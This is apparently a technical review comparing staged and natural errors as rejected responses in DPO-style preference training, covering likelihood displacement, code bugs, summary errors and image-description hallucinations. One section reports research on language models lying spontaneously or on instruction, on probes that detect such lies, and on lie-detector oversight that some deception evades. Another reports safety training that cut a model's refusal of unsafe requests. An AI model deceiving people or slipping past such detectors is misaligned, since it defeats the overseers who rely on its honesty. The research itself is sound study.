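Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO's own weight shrinks too slowly to protect against "easy negatives", so they multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a further "cooling weight":

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}-\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here ℓ̄ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected response under the current policy. With their settings of −3 for the floor and 1 for τ, the downward push on a rejected response keeps 88 per cent of its strength when the average is −1 and 12 per cent when it is −5. Unlike DPO's weight, this weight can be small from the first training step.

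But it would miss many instructed errors. Suppose the model gives one word in a 12-word caption a probability of 1 per cent and each of the others 60 per cent. The average log-probability is about −0.85, so the caption keeps nearly 90 per cent of its push, including the push on the 1 per cent word, where squeezing is most likely.

Zhang and colleagues' ablations, which remove one component at a time, only partly support the cooling weight. The full method scores 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant lowers the score by 1.1 points. Training on the extremely easy negatives that the method normally filters out lowers it by 5.2, and skipping a smoothed fine-tuning stage before DPO lowers it by 5.0. Discarding the easiest negatives seems to matter more than adapting the weight on the rest.

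### When the chosen response falls

In the four-caption table, the correct caption becomes more probable whenever the chosen term is present. In real models, the chosen responses can become less probable even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

They produced it in about the simplest setting possible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model answered with a single token indicating whether it agreed. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of answers.

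When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of answering "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at worst. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of answering "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. These figures are averages of the largest drop during each run, so the final values may be less extreme. Each run used one prompt and one-token answers, so neither long responses nor conflicts between examples can have caused the drops.

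The table does not capture this because it gives each caption a separate logit. In a language model, a token's logit is the inner product of the token's vector and the context's vector, so changing the context vector shifts every token's logit at once.

Suppose each vector were a single number for how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of their difference, which is −1 − (−2), or +1. A step of +1 lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, but raises that of "Yes" by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both and the model outputs "Yes".

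Razin and colleagues show in theory that longer responses face a similar risk when the chosen and rejected halves have similar internal representations. They measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors at all positions in the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

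A higher score means that the chosen and rejected responses are more similar and that the chosen response's probability is more likely to fall. Because the formula uses sums, a rejected response that is longer but otherwise similar gets a higher score. In standard datasets, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while simpler measures based on shared tokens did not.

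In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. They had sampled the preference pairs from the model itself, and many pairs contrasted two refusals. The rate fell because training moved probability from the preferred refusals to compliant answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a separate term to raise the probability of the chosen response, of the kind Li and colleagues use for video.

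Researchers disagree about how displacement relates to squeezing. The paper on sharpness-aware training treats them as two names for one effect, and Ren and Sutherland consider Razin and colleagues' conclusions close to their own. But for a developer choosing negatives, the two accounts imply different risks, and a pair that avoids one can still carry the other. Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is improbable, which counts against instructed errors in an unusual style. In Razin and colleagues' account, displacement is worst when the chosen and rejected responses are similar, which counts against light edits and pairs of near-identical samples from the policy.

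Cho and colleagues look for the cause in the DPO loss, which can approach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 rounds on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback, a large set of rated answers from many models. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses, the rejected one faster, and also lowered their combined probability. Most DPO runs repeat their examples far less, so we can infer little about ordinary training from the size of the fall.

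Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *3D-Properties* from the slope of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen response (π⁺) and the rejected response (π⁻). The slope for the rejected response is steeper by a factor of π⁺/π⁻. As π⁻ approaches zero, that slope grows without limit, while the slope for the chosen response vanishes. They conclude that DPO eventually only suppresses rejected responses.

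Part of this contrast comes from measuring slopes with respect to probabilities. A model adjusts logits, and a given change in a logit changes a small probability only slightly. With respect to log-probabilities, the slopes for the two responses are equal and opposite, and both shrink as the pair's weight shrinks. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale, but maintain that the effect matters for whole responses. A real asymmetry remains, because a log-probability can fall indefinitely but cannot rise above zero.

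These studies also differ on where the lost probability goes. Ren and Sutherland expect it to gather on the model's most likely output. Yan and colleagues expect it to spread over responses that appear in no pair, and they observe this in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses. Only two of the ten are absent from the training data, so if the other eight all become less likely, the probability must go to those two. The toy result therefore doesn't show which prediction holds for a language model, which has countless possible responses.

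Cho and colleagues' remedy, Bounded DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. Once the policy's contribution to the mixture is small, lowering it further barely changes the loss. With an equal mixture, the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 25.25 to 27.15 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.73 to 74.28 for a 7-billion-parameter one, with one run per configuration. The method limits how far training lowers a rejected response's probability, but it doesn't favour common mistakes over rare ones, because at the start the bound halves the downward push on every rejected response.

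### Own errors against another model's errors

Yan and colleagues also varied where the chosen and rejected responses to mathematics problems came from. In some conditions, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. In others, the chosen response was the dataset's own solution, or the rejected response came from Qwen, a weaker 7-billion-parameter model. All the rejected responses were ordinary attempts, so the experiment compares natural errors from two sources and includes no deliberately instructed ones.

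The score in the table is the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets. The other columns show how much the average log-probability per token changed during training.

| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B: score | 13B: chosen | 13B: rejected | 33B: score | 33B: chosen | 33B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | – | – | 44.5 | – | – |
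| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1 | −0.050 | −0.059 | 47.5 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9 | +0.051 | −0.306 | 44.2 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 28.3 | +0.068 | −0.174 | 44.5 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8 | +0.085 | −0.116 | 46.6 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

When the chosen solutions came from Baichuan2-33B, using its errors as negatives gave results 8.8 points better than using Qwen's for the 13-billion-parameter model and 3.0 points better for the 33-billion-parameter one. When the chosen solutions came from the dataset, Baichuan's errors were 6.0 points better for the smaller model but 2.4 points worse for the larger. The advantage of using a model's own errors therefore depends on the chosen solutions they are paired with. Yan and colleagues warn against pairing textbook solutions with a model's own mistakes, and OPA-DPO, a method for image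 models, is based on a similar objection to off-policy chosen responses.

The smaller model's "on-policy" responses came from the 33-billion-parameter model, because the smaller one produced too few good solutions. Yan and colleagues consider the two models' outputs similar enough, but the smaller model gave those solutions a typical probability of about 0.40 per token, while the larger model gave them 0.70. So, strictly, only the right-hand half of the table tests the effect of training a model on its own errors.

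The chosen response lost probability only when both responses in the pair came from Baichuan. The fall was small, and that condition produced the best score for both models. This fits poorly with Cho and colleagues' claim that DPO's most significant limitation is its failure to raise the probability of chosen responses. Razin and colleagues' distinction helps explain the result, since a fall is harmless if equally good responses gain probability.

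Yan and colleagues instead credit the slow decline in the rejected responses' probabilities. This explanation fits the best condition but not the others. For the smaller model, the condition with the second-slowest decline scored worst.

Zhang and colleagues provide the only comparison here between staged errors and a model's own outputs, but in their test the staged errors worked better. Their usual rejected captions are human captions that a GPT-4 model has altered slightly. They also tried captions generated by the model they were about to train, using beam search, which looks for highly probable outputs. Ordinary DPO raised the CIDEr score from 136.8 to 137.2 with the altered captions and lowered it to 135.5 with the model's own.

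However, Zhang and colleagues did not check that those captions were wrong. They chose one at random from five candidates and required only that it differ from the human caption. Many were probably correct descriptions worded differently, and training against them would penalize good captions. The comparison is therefore between deliberate errors and unfiltered samples, which were the worst negatives in the earlier four-caption example.

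Zhang and colleagues suggest that beam search produces more "easy negatives". This is hard to reconcile with their definition of an easy negative as one to which the model assigns low probability. Mislabelled correct captions seem a better explanation.

### Early and late in training

Most of these accounts start from the effect of a single update. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, object that such effects may not last when the chosen and rejected terms act together over a whole run. They collect answers from the finished model, then calculate at earlier checkpoints whether each term separately would make those answers more or less likely. This estimate, the inner product of two gradients, closely matched the actual effect of single updates.

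The first test used Pythia-2.8B, trained on UltraFeedback, and new prompts from the same dataset. The chosen term moved the model towards its final answers, and the rejected term had no clear effect. The second test used prompts from a different collection of requests for help. Early in training, the chosen term again moved the model towards its final answers while the rejected term pulled it away, but later the rejected term moved it towards them and the chosen term pulled it away. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late contribution from the rejected term. When training used only negatives, to make a model forget information, the negatives steered the model consistently, so the mixed pattern seems to come from the presence of the chosen term.

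Pulling away from the final answers was useful. Wang and colleagues removed the rejected term early in training and, in a separate run, the chosen term late in training, in each case when that term was the one pulling away. Judges preferred the model's answers less often after either change. A schedule that gradually shifts weight from the chosen term to the rejected one did better than standard DPO on average over three runs.

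This conflicts with Yan and colleagues' view that late training declines into suppression. Wang and colleagues think the rejected term late in training may partly explain how DPO generalises to unfamiliar prompts. The two studies measured different things, and neither rules the other out. A final answer is not necessarily a good one, and Yan and colleagues tested mathematics, where a drop in probability at a single step can spoil a solution.

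If negatives matter most late in training, instructed errors that share an obvious cue have a further disadvantage, because DPO may give their pairs almost no weight by then. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't test this directly, because UltraFeedback's rejected responses are ordinary answers from other models.

### Inside the network

A model can still be able to produce a response after training lowers that response's probability. Andrew Lee and colleagues examined this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using toxic language. They trained GPT-2 medium with DPO on pairs of continuations. They used the model's ordinary output as the chosen continuation and generated the rejected one by steering the same model's internal activity towards toxic text, so these negatives closely resemble instructed errors.

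After training, the model produced much less toxic text, but the neurons that promote toxic words had almost the same weights as before. Small changes elsewhere in the model kept these neurons from activating. When Lee and colleagues strengthened the inputs to a handful of them, the toxic output returned.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025) revises this explanation. Across four models, reduced activation of toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect. Most of the effect came from small shifts in a very large number of neurons, some contributing less in a toxic direction and others contributing more in the opposite direction. The change is therefore more widespread than a bypass around a few neurons, but DPO still alters the neurons' activity more than it removes what the model had learned.

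Both studies used steered toxic text as the rejected response. Neither repeated the analysis with toxic text that a model produced without steering, so they don't show whether natural negatives would change the underlying neurons more deeply. The gradient gives some reason to expect a difference, because the neurons behind unsteered text are already active on ordinary inputs. This remains a guess until someone trains the same model on both kinds of negative and compares the weights.

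## Direct comparisons of staged and real errors

Code is convenient for comparing staged errors with real ones, because a failing test can expose a bug whether it was planted or accidental. Software engineers have long planted bugs to measure how good a set of tests is. They make small changes to a working program, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and count how many of the altered versions, called mutants, the tests catch.

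Judging tests by the mutants they catch only works if mutants behave like real faults. René Just and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For 73 per cent of the faults, tests that caught the real fault also caught at least one mutant that comparable tests had missed. The standard mutants included no such match for the other 27 per cent. The criterion is also loose, since a mutant can fail the same tests as a real fault without resembling it. A match of this kind may be good enough for judging tests but not for training a model on the text of mistakes.

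### Bugs that people inserted

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared inserted bugs with natural ones while training critics at OpenAI, which are language models that read a question and an answer and point out problems in the answer. For the inserted set, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's Python answers and described each bug as if they had found it in code review. The natural set contained ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault. The paper does not report the number of bugs, but its token totals imply at least 7,000 training questions.

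The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average than the natural ones, so staged errors need not be crude. But the collection methods probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI asked contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, though it did not enforce this strictly. The natural bugs were all ones that raters had already noticed. Bugs that ChatGPT made and nobody spotted are missing from both sets.

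The two sets also contained different kinds of bug, which affected the critic because most of its training data had inserted bugs. Relative to ChatGPT, the critic did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer in the inserted set. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time on inserted bugs and 63 per cent of the time on natural bugs.

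Even so, critics trained without the inserted bugs, only on unmodified answers, did much worse on both sets in automated evaluations with GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect the labels were responsible, because contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument for contrasting prompts. However, many of the unmodified answers had no serious bug, and none came with a reference description, so natural bugs with equally good descriptions might have worked just as well.

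McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell altered code from good code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the inserted bugs had no giveaway as obvious as the word "while" in the captioning example. But this test compared inserted bugs with good code, so it could not show whether they look like natural bugs.

### Bugs that an agent made on request or by accident

Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, come closer to varying only whether the bug is intended. They gave the same coding agent, which lets Claude Sonnet 4 edit files and run commands, two tasks in a shared pool of 128 code repositories. To produce instructed bugs, they asked the agent for a subtle bug. For natural bugs, they asked for a new feature that would leave existing functions intact and kept the result if it made an existing test fail.

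A language model sorted the bugs into ten categories. The natural bugs were spread fairly evenly, much like bugs from human edits, whereas most instructed bugs fell into either inconsistent stored state or unintended changes to shared data. Sonwane and colleagues attribute this to the bugs being intentional, but their prompt is at least partly responsible, because it suggests, among other things, global variables that change between calls and objects that several functions share without copying. A prompt that drew the bug type at random, as MediPhi's developers did for text, might have produced a much wider spread.

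The instructed bugs were mostly closer to real ones in size and difficulty. The table compares both kinds with SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The last three rows show how often each model fixed the bugs with the same agent software.

| | Real benchmark | Instructed bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number analysed | 500 | 1,000 | 785 |
| Files changed (average) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
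| Net lines changed (average) | 5.6 | 12.4 | 415.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The line counts exaggerate the size of the natural bugs because they include the whole new feature. Some of these bugs may not be mistakes. In one example, the agent apparently added a provider of technology terms to Faker, a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because its list of expected providers did not include the new one. In another, a test failed with a message congratulating the developer on improving a colour contrast. A human developer would probably update the test in both cases. Failures like these could make the natural set look harder than it is.

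Sonwane and colleagues then tested the bugs as training material. They first trained Qwen3-32B on 5,621 successful repairs of older bugs, which brought its benchmark score to 49.9 per cent. Training on about 1,200 further repairs of instructed bugs left the score unchanged, while the same number of repairs of natural bugs raised it to 51.9 per cent, a gain of about ten problems out of 500. The difference in consistency was larger, with the model solving 39.4 per cent of problems in all three runs after training on natural bugs and 33.0 per cent after training on instructed ones. The share solved in at least one run was almost the same, at 64.4 and 65.0 per cent respectively.

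The advantage did not appear in the 14-billion-parameter model. Supervised training on repairs of natural bugs lowered its score from 41.1 to 40.4 per cent, although reinforcement learning on the same bugs raised it to 42.2. The experiments at this size included no instructed bugs, so the evidence that natural bugs are better training material comes from a small difference at one model size.

### Factual errors in summaries

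Natural errors in text are harder to verify, so researchers usually need people to mark them. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, used such annotations to test whether artificial errors can train a detector of false summaries. They made the artificial errors in two ways. The first used a script to alter correct summaries by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, adding negations or inserting noise. The second took the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, assuming that lower-ranked paraphrases contain more mistakes. The errors in these paraphrases are natural, but they come from a model doing a different task.

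The detectors were trained on 40,000 to 50,000 examples for each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail has summaries of several sentences that stay close to the article, while XSum has one-sentence summaries that rephrase it heavily. The detectors were right more than 90 per cent of the time on new artificial errors. The table shows how the best detector of each kind did on real summaries, with accuracy averaged so that guessing scores 50 per cent.

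| Training errors | Real CNN/DailyMail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted changes | 76.7% | 53.6% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Human-marked XSum errors | 55.9% | 78.7% |

The test sets had 503 CNN/DailyMail summaries from ten models and 500 XSum examples. On XSum, detectors trained on artificial errors did little better than guessing, whereas training on 2,000 human-marked examples was enough to reach 78.7 per cent.

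Differences in error types help explain these results. Goyal and Durrett inspected 100 XSum summaries from the model BART and found that 60 per cent of the errors added information not in the article. Errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries usually mixed up events from the article, often because the summarizer had compressed or merged sentences. The script produced some errors about events, but almost all came from swapped pronouns.

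In the last row of the table, the detector trained on real XSum errors did far worse on CNN/DailyMail than one trained on scripted changes to CNN/DailyMail summaries. The training articles differed as well as the errors, so error type alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, natural errors from a different setting can be worse training examples than artificial errors from the setting where the detector will be used.

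Goyal and Durrett also noticed that accuracy on real errors fluctuated widely during training while accuracy on artificial errors stayed constant. A developer who checks progress only on artificial errors could therefore unknowingly stop training when accuracy on real errors is low.

Artificial errors can be more useful when a language model writes them. *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) uses models that fill gaps in a text to produce false versions of summaries, then trains another model to correct them. The corrector made summaries from nine models more factually consistent across two datasets. It also often rewrote summaries that were already correct, so it works best with a separate detector that chooses which summaries to change. A corrector can work even if the errors in its training data don't occur in their natural proportions, as long as the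 data includes something similar to each mistake it has to fix.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Research on deception offers a more direct test of what an instruction changes, because the same model can lie with or without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios that included a true fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to answer deceptively, by making something up or leaving something out. Others only gave it a reason to deceive. Luikham trained probes (simple classifiers of a model's internal activity) to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones.

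Probes trained on spontaneous lies classified 98.0 per cent of the instructed cases correctly, with honest and deceptive answers weighted equally. Probes trained on the instructed cases reached at most 89.3 per cent on the spontaneous ones, compared with 93.4 per cent for probes trained and tested on spontaneous lies. The 89.3 per cent came from reading the activity at the end of the prompt during training and at the answer during testing, which was the most favourable choice of positions.

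Identifying the type of lie was much harder. Probes trained on instructed lies recognised only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions, while classifying over 99 per cent of honest answers correctly. In effect, they labelled most spontaneous lies as honest. Probes trained on spontaneous lies recognised all the instructed fabrications and 92 per cent of the instructed omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the more obvious ones. Another possible reason is that the noisier labels on the spontaneous lies, which came from a judge model, kept the probes from relying on features of one setting.

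Luikham also compared the average change in internal activity that accompanies each kind of lie, using the cosine between the two changes. The cosine is 1 if the changes point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. While the model was answering, it was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the end of the prompt, just before the answer, it was 0.05 and 0.01. The two kinds of lie therefore seem to start from different internal states and become more alike as the model writes.

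Subtracting the instructed direction from the model's activity turned 28 of 29 spontaneous fabrications (97 per cent) into honest answers. Subtracting the spontaneous direction did this for 25 of them (86 per cent), and subtracting random directions did it for 35 per cent on average. The difference between the first two results is slight, but both are far above the random result. Instructed and spontaneous lies probably share some internal mechanisms, at least in this model and in scenarios that another language model wrote.

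In every scenario, the prompt gave the model the true fact, so even a spontaneous lie was different from an honest mistake. A captioner told to swap the door and the car has to work out the correct order before it can reliably get it wrong, while one that swaps them by mistake may never have worked it out. In this respect, an instructed error may be closer to a lie than to the mistakes that preference training usually targets.

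Poor transfer between kinds of lie can also damage preference data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a lie detector to decide which responses to send to an expensive, reliable labeller. The labels train a reward model, which guides reinforcement learning. With the detector set to catch 99 per cent of lies, the share of responses with undetected deception fell from 34 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14 per cent for a 405-billion-parameter one.

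These results depended on training the detector on data similar to the preference data. When the two differed, the detector flagged many more truthful responses, sometimes too many for the method to be practical. A cheaper version of the method gives every flagged response a negative reward, so false alarms would teach the model to avoid true answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also collected lies from the model they were training, but they used prompts to elicit them and acknowledge that the data are not strictly on-policy.

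### Natural errors from different models

Natural errors vary in frequency and type from one model to another, so staged errors have no single set to match. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), a benchmark of human-marked errors, one older summarizer made factual errors in 26 per cent of its CNN/DailyMail summaries and another did so in 74 per cent. Older recurrent networks made a higher proportion of grammatical errors. Pretrained transformers made fewer mistakes about who did what, but they still had trouble with links between sentences, such as what a pronoun refers to.

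Even among models of the same period, the kind of error varies with model size. Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026), in *TOUMAII*, built about 4.5 million preference pairs for tool calling, in which a model has to request an outside function in an exact format. Each chosen response is a reference call from an existing dataset, and each rejected response is an ordinary attempt by one of six small models. The smallest, with 350 million parameters, mostly failed by making no tool call, which accounted for up to 75 per cent of its failures depending on the source data. Larger models more often chose the right function but gave it the wrong arguments, which accounted for up to 50 per cent of their failures.

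Training a larger model on the smallest one's failures would mostly teach it to make a call, which it may already do reliably. The pairs could contain few examples of the arguments the larger model gets wrong. The captioner trained against false simultaneity had the same problem, but here the small model failed without being instructed to.

These figures count mismatches with the reference call, not proven errors. In one pair, the rejected call differs from the reference only in having "USD" instead of "usd", which would matter to some software but not to others. Pötzsch and colleagues acknowledge that some rejected calls may be valid alternatives. They also removed about 2.8 million of 9.6 million candidate pairs because the response matched the reference, so the percentages describe how each model fails rather than how often it fails.

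Natural errors may occur in proportions unsuitable for training, even when they all come from one model. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained models to extract the statements that agree, conflict or appear in only one of two accounts of the same event. For DPO, they took rejected answers from a 1-billion-parameter model and sorted its errors into omissions, false additions and replacements. The mix was uneven across tasks, so they set a target share for each error type. For conflicting statements, they aimed for 45 per cent replacements, 40 per cent false additions and 15 per cent omissions.

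Replacements got the largest share because they keep the number of extracted items the same. If the number changed, the model might learn to prefer longer or shorter answers without learning which items are correct. For the same reason, Hossain and Karmaker limited omissions and false additions to about a quarter of the correct number of items, but always allowed at least one. For example, if the correct answer had two conflicts and the small model missed both, they would not use its answer. When they had no suitable natural error, they created one by adding, removing or replacing items in the correct answer, using plausible but wrong statements from the same two accounts.

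The resulting data are partly natural and partly staged, and by design they don't match how often the small model makes each kind of error. DPO on these data gave mixed results. With Qwen-3-8B, it raised the score for finding agreements from 40.7 to 46.3 but lowered the score for conflicts from 22.7 to 18.6. Because the rejected answers came from another model and the balance of errors did not vary, the results can't show whether balancing the errors helped.

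### Four senses of resemblance

The studies use different standards of resemblance. Staged captions could resemble the errors of the first captioner in the theory section in four ways:

- **Types:** they include swaps, omissions and false simultaneity.
- **Frequencies:** 70 per cent are swaps, 25 per cent omissions and 5 per cent false simultaneity.
- **Probability:** the captioner is about as likely to write these exact captions, given the ordinary prompt, as it is to write its own errors.
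- **Cause:** they arise from the same failure inside the model, such as losing track of the order of events.

A set of errors can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a script could reproduce the right error frequencies but use wording that the captioner would almost never produce. The next table shows which kinds of resemblance the main studies examined.

| Study | Types and frequencies | Probability under the model | Cause |
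|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Partly, through types the critic left out | No | No |
| Sonwane and colleagues | Yes, in ten categories | No | Varied through the prompt but not measured |
| Goyal and Durrett | Yes, by hand | No | No |
| Luikham | Only whether type detectors transfer | No | Partly, through internal activity |
| Pötzsch and colleagues | Yes, but only between natural errors | No | No |

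Just and colleagues used another standard, whether the same tests catch both kinds of fault. None of these studies measured how probable the errors were under a model about to be trained on them, although the later image study APASI includes histograms of such probabilities. This is a serious gap for anyone choosing negatives for DPO.

Detecting an error is also a different task from learning not to make it. A detector receives the error as input, so it can learn from a bug that the policy would never write. In DPO, the squeezing effect makes such a bug a risky negative. The BugPilot experiments are even further from DPO, because the model receives the bug as part of the problem and learns to fix it. Nothing in the training directly makes the model less likely to write such a bug.

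In theory, with independent draws, an ideal detector trained to separate chosen from rejected responses would measure the same thing as DPO's ideal implicit reward. If a detector trained on scripted errors can't recognise real ones, a DPO model trained on scripted errors may also fail to give real errors a low implicit reward. However, Goyal and Durrett's detectors were much smaller than current language models, and a larger model might generalise better from the same data.

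Good detection is weaker evidence that DPO will work. A policy can give the swapped caption a lower implicit reward than the correct one and still produce it more often if it started out far more probable.

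## Experiments on image and video description

Developers of image-description models have trained on nearly every kind of rejected response, often starting from the same open model, LLaVA-1.5. Their experiments measure what a model does after preference training, whereas most comparisons in the previous section looked at the errors themselves. However, few of the experiments change only the source of the negatives.

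### Counting invented objects

In this field, a hallucination is a claim in a description that the image does not support. Usually, the description mentions an object that isn't there. For example, a description of a kitchen might mention a missing refrigerator as if it were present, because most kitchens have one.

Almost every paper uses two benchmarks, AMBER and Object HalBench. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) defines both. AMBER has 1,004 images, each with a list of the objects in it. The model describes each image, and a program extracts the nouns, keeps those in the benchmark's vocabulary and compares them with the list. The hallucination rate is the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object. A second score, CHAIR, is the share of object mentions that are wrong. Object HalBench works similarly, with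 80 kinds of object in photographs from COCO, and reports one hallucination rate per response and one per mention.

If a description names ten objects and one is absent from the image, its CHAIR score is 10 per cent, but the hallucination rate counts the whole description as hallucinated. A model can improve both scores by naming fewer objects, because it then has fewer chances to be wrong. AMBER therefore also reports coverage, the share of the listed objects that the model mentions. None of these scores detects a wrong colour or two events in the wrong order.

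### Injection, correction and self-sampling

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) sort earlier methods into three classes and propose their own method, OPA-DPO.

Injection methods add errors to a correct description. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced POVID, which has GPT-4V insert plausible hallucinations into a correct answer. POVID also distorts images to trigger the model's own hallucinations, so only some of the errors in its negatives are deliberate. HALVA replaces phrases for objects in the image with phrases for objects that aren't there.

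Correction methods take a description written by the model, find and correct its hallucinations, and use the corrected version as the chosen response. People do this in RLHF-V, and GPT-4 does it in HA-DPO. HSA-DPO trains a detector to find faulty sentences before rewriting them.

RLAIF-V is the only self-sampling method in the classification. The policy writes several descriptions of the same image, and another model judges which contain fewer false claims.

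The table shows Yang, Luo and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They retested the released models where they could and took HALVA's figures from its paper.

| Method | Source of the rejected responses | Training examples | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| POVID | Injected errors and distorted images | 17,000 | 34.3% | 51.3% |
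| HALVA | Injected errors | 21,500 | 32.2% | 53.0% |
| HA-DPO | A model's errors, reworded by GPT-4 | 6,000 | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| RLAIF-V | The policy's own samples | 16,000 | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| OPA-DPO | The policy's own samples | 4,800 | 11.6% | 47.9% |

Yang, Luo and colleagues argue that injecting hallucinations fails because they do not come from the model, so training barely lowers the probability of the hallucinations it does produce. The four-caption example led to the same prediction. But HA-DPO starts from real errors and does no better than POVID, so the origin of the errors cannot by itself explain the results in the table.

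### Real mistakes in another model's words

HA-DPO's rejected responses are less natural than the classification implies. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) have a model describe images from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed annotations. GPT-4 uses the annotations to find and correct hallucinations in the descriptions. It then rewrites both the faulty description and the corrected one, so the rejected response contains the model's original mistake in GPT-4's wording.

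Zhao and colleagues used rewriting to keep DPO from learning GPT-4's style instead of the facts. Without it, the model's sentences became less and less fluent until it repeated the same word or sentence, as the squeezing effect would also predict. Rewriting prevented this, but it probably made both responses in each pair off-policy.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, tested how much such rewriting hurts results. Their method, SENTINEL, builds a description one sentence at a time. The policy proposes several next sentences, and two object detectors check whether the objects mentioned in each are in the image. A sentence can become the rejected half of a pair if both detectors fail to find one of its objects, or the chosen half if both find all of them. SENTINEL then adds a sentence without hallucinated objects to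 the description and repeats the process.

Training on 8,600 of these pairs lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7 to 4.3 per cent. When GPT-4 reworded both sentences in each pair, the rate still fell to 4.8 per cent. On MM-Vet, a test of general ability, the model scored 31.1 before this training, 32.6 after training on the original pairs and 31.3 after training on the reworded pairs. Rewording removed most of the gain in general ability but hardly any of the reduction in hallucinations.

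Rewording one sentence may be less disruptive than rewording a whole description, since the text before that sentence is still the policy's own. Even so, this result makes it hard to attribute most of HA-DPO's poor performance to GPT-4's wording. In the same study, HA-DPO's rate was 37.0 per cent, and it fell to 8.0 per cent when Peng and colleagues combined HA-DPO's data with 6,000 of their own pairs.

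The text before the rejected sentence mattered more than the sentence's wording. The rate after training was 8.6 per cent when SENTINEL continued from the model's ordinary output instead of a clean sentence, and 14.3 per cent when it deliberately continued from a hallucinated sentence. All three versions used the policy's own errors, so negatives from the same source can vary widely in how effective they are in training.

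Results on the larger LLaVA-1.5 model, which has 13 billion parameters, also do not fit the classification. Without preference training, the model had an AMBER hallucination rate of 31.8 per cent. HSA-DPO lowered that to 13.4 per cent, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8, and RLHF-V lowered it to 25.1 per cent using only 1,400 human corrections. HSA-DPO, RLHF-V and HA-DPO all belong to the correction class, yet their results range from nearly the best to no improvement.

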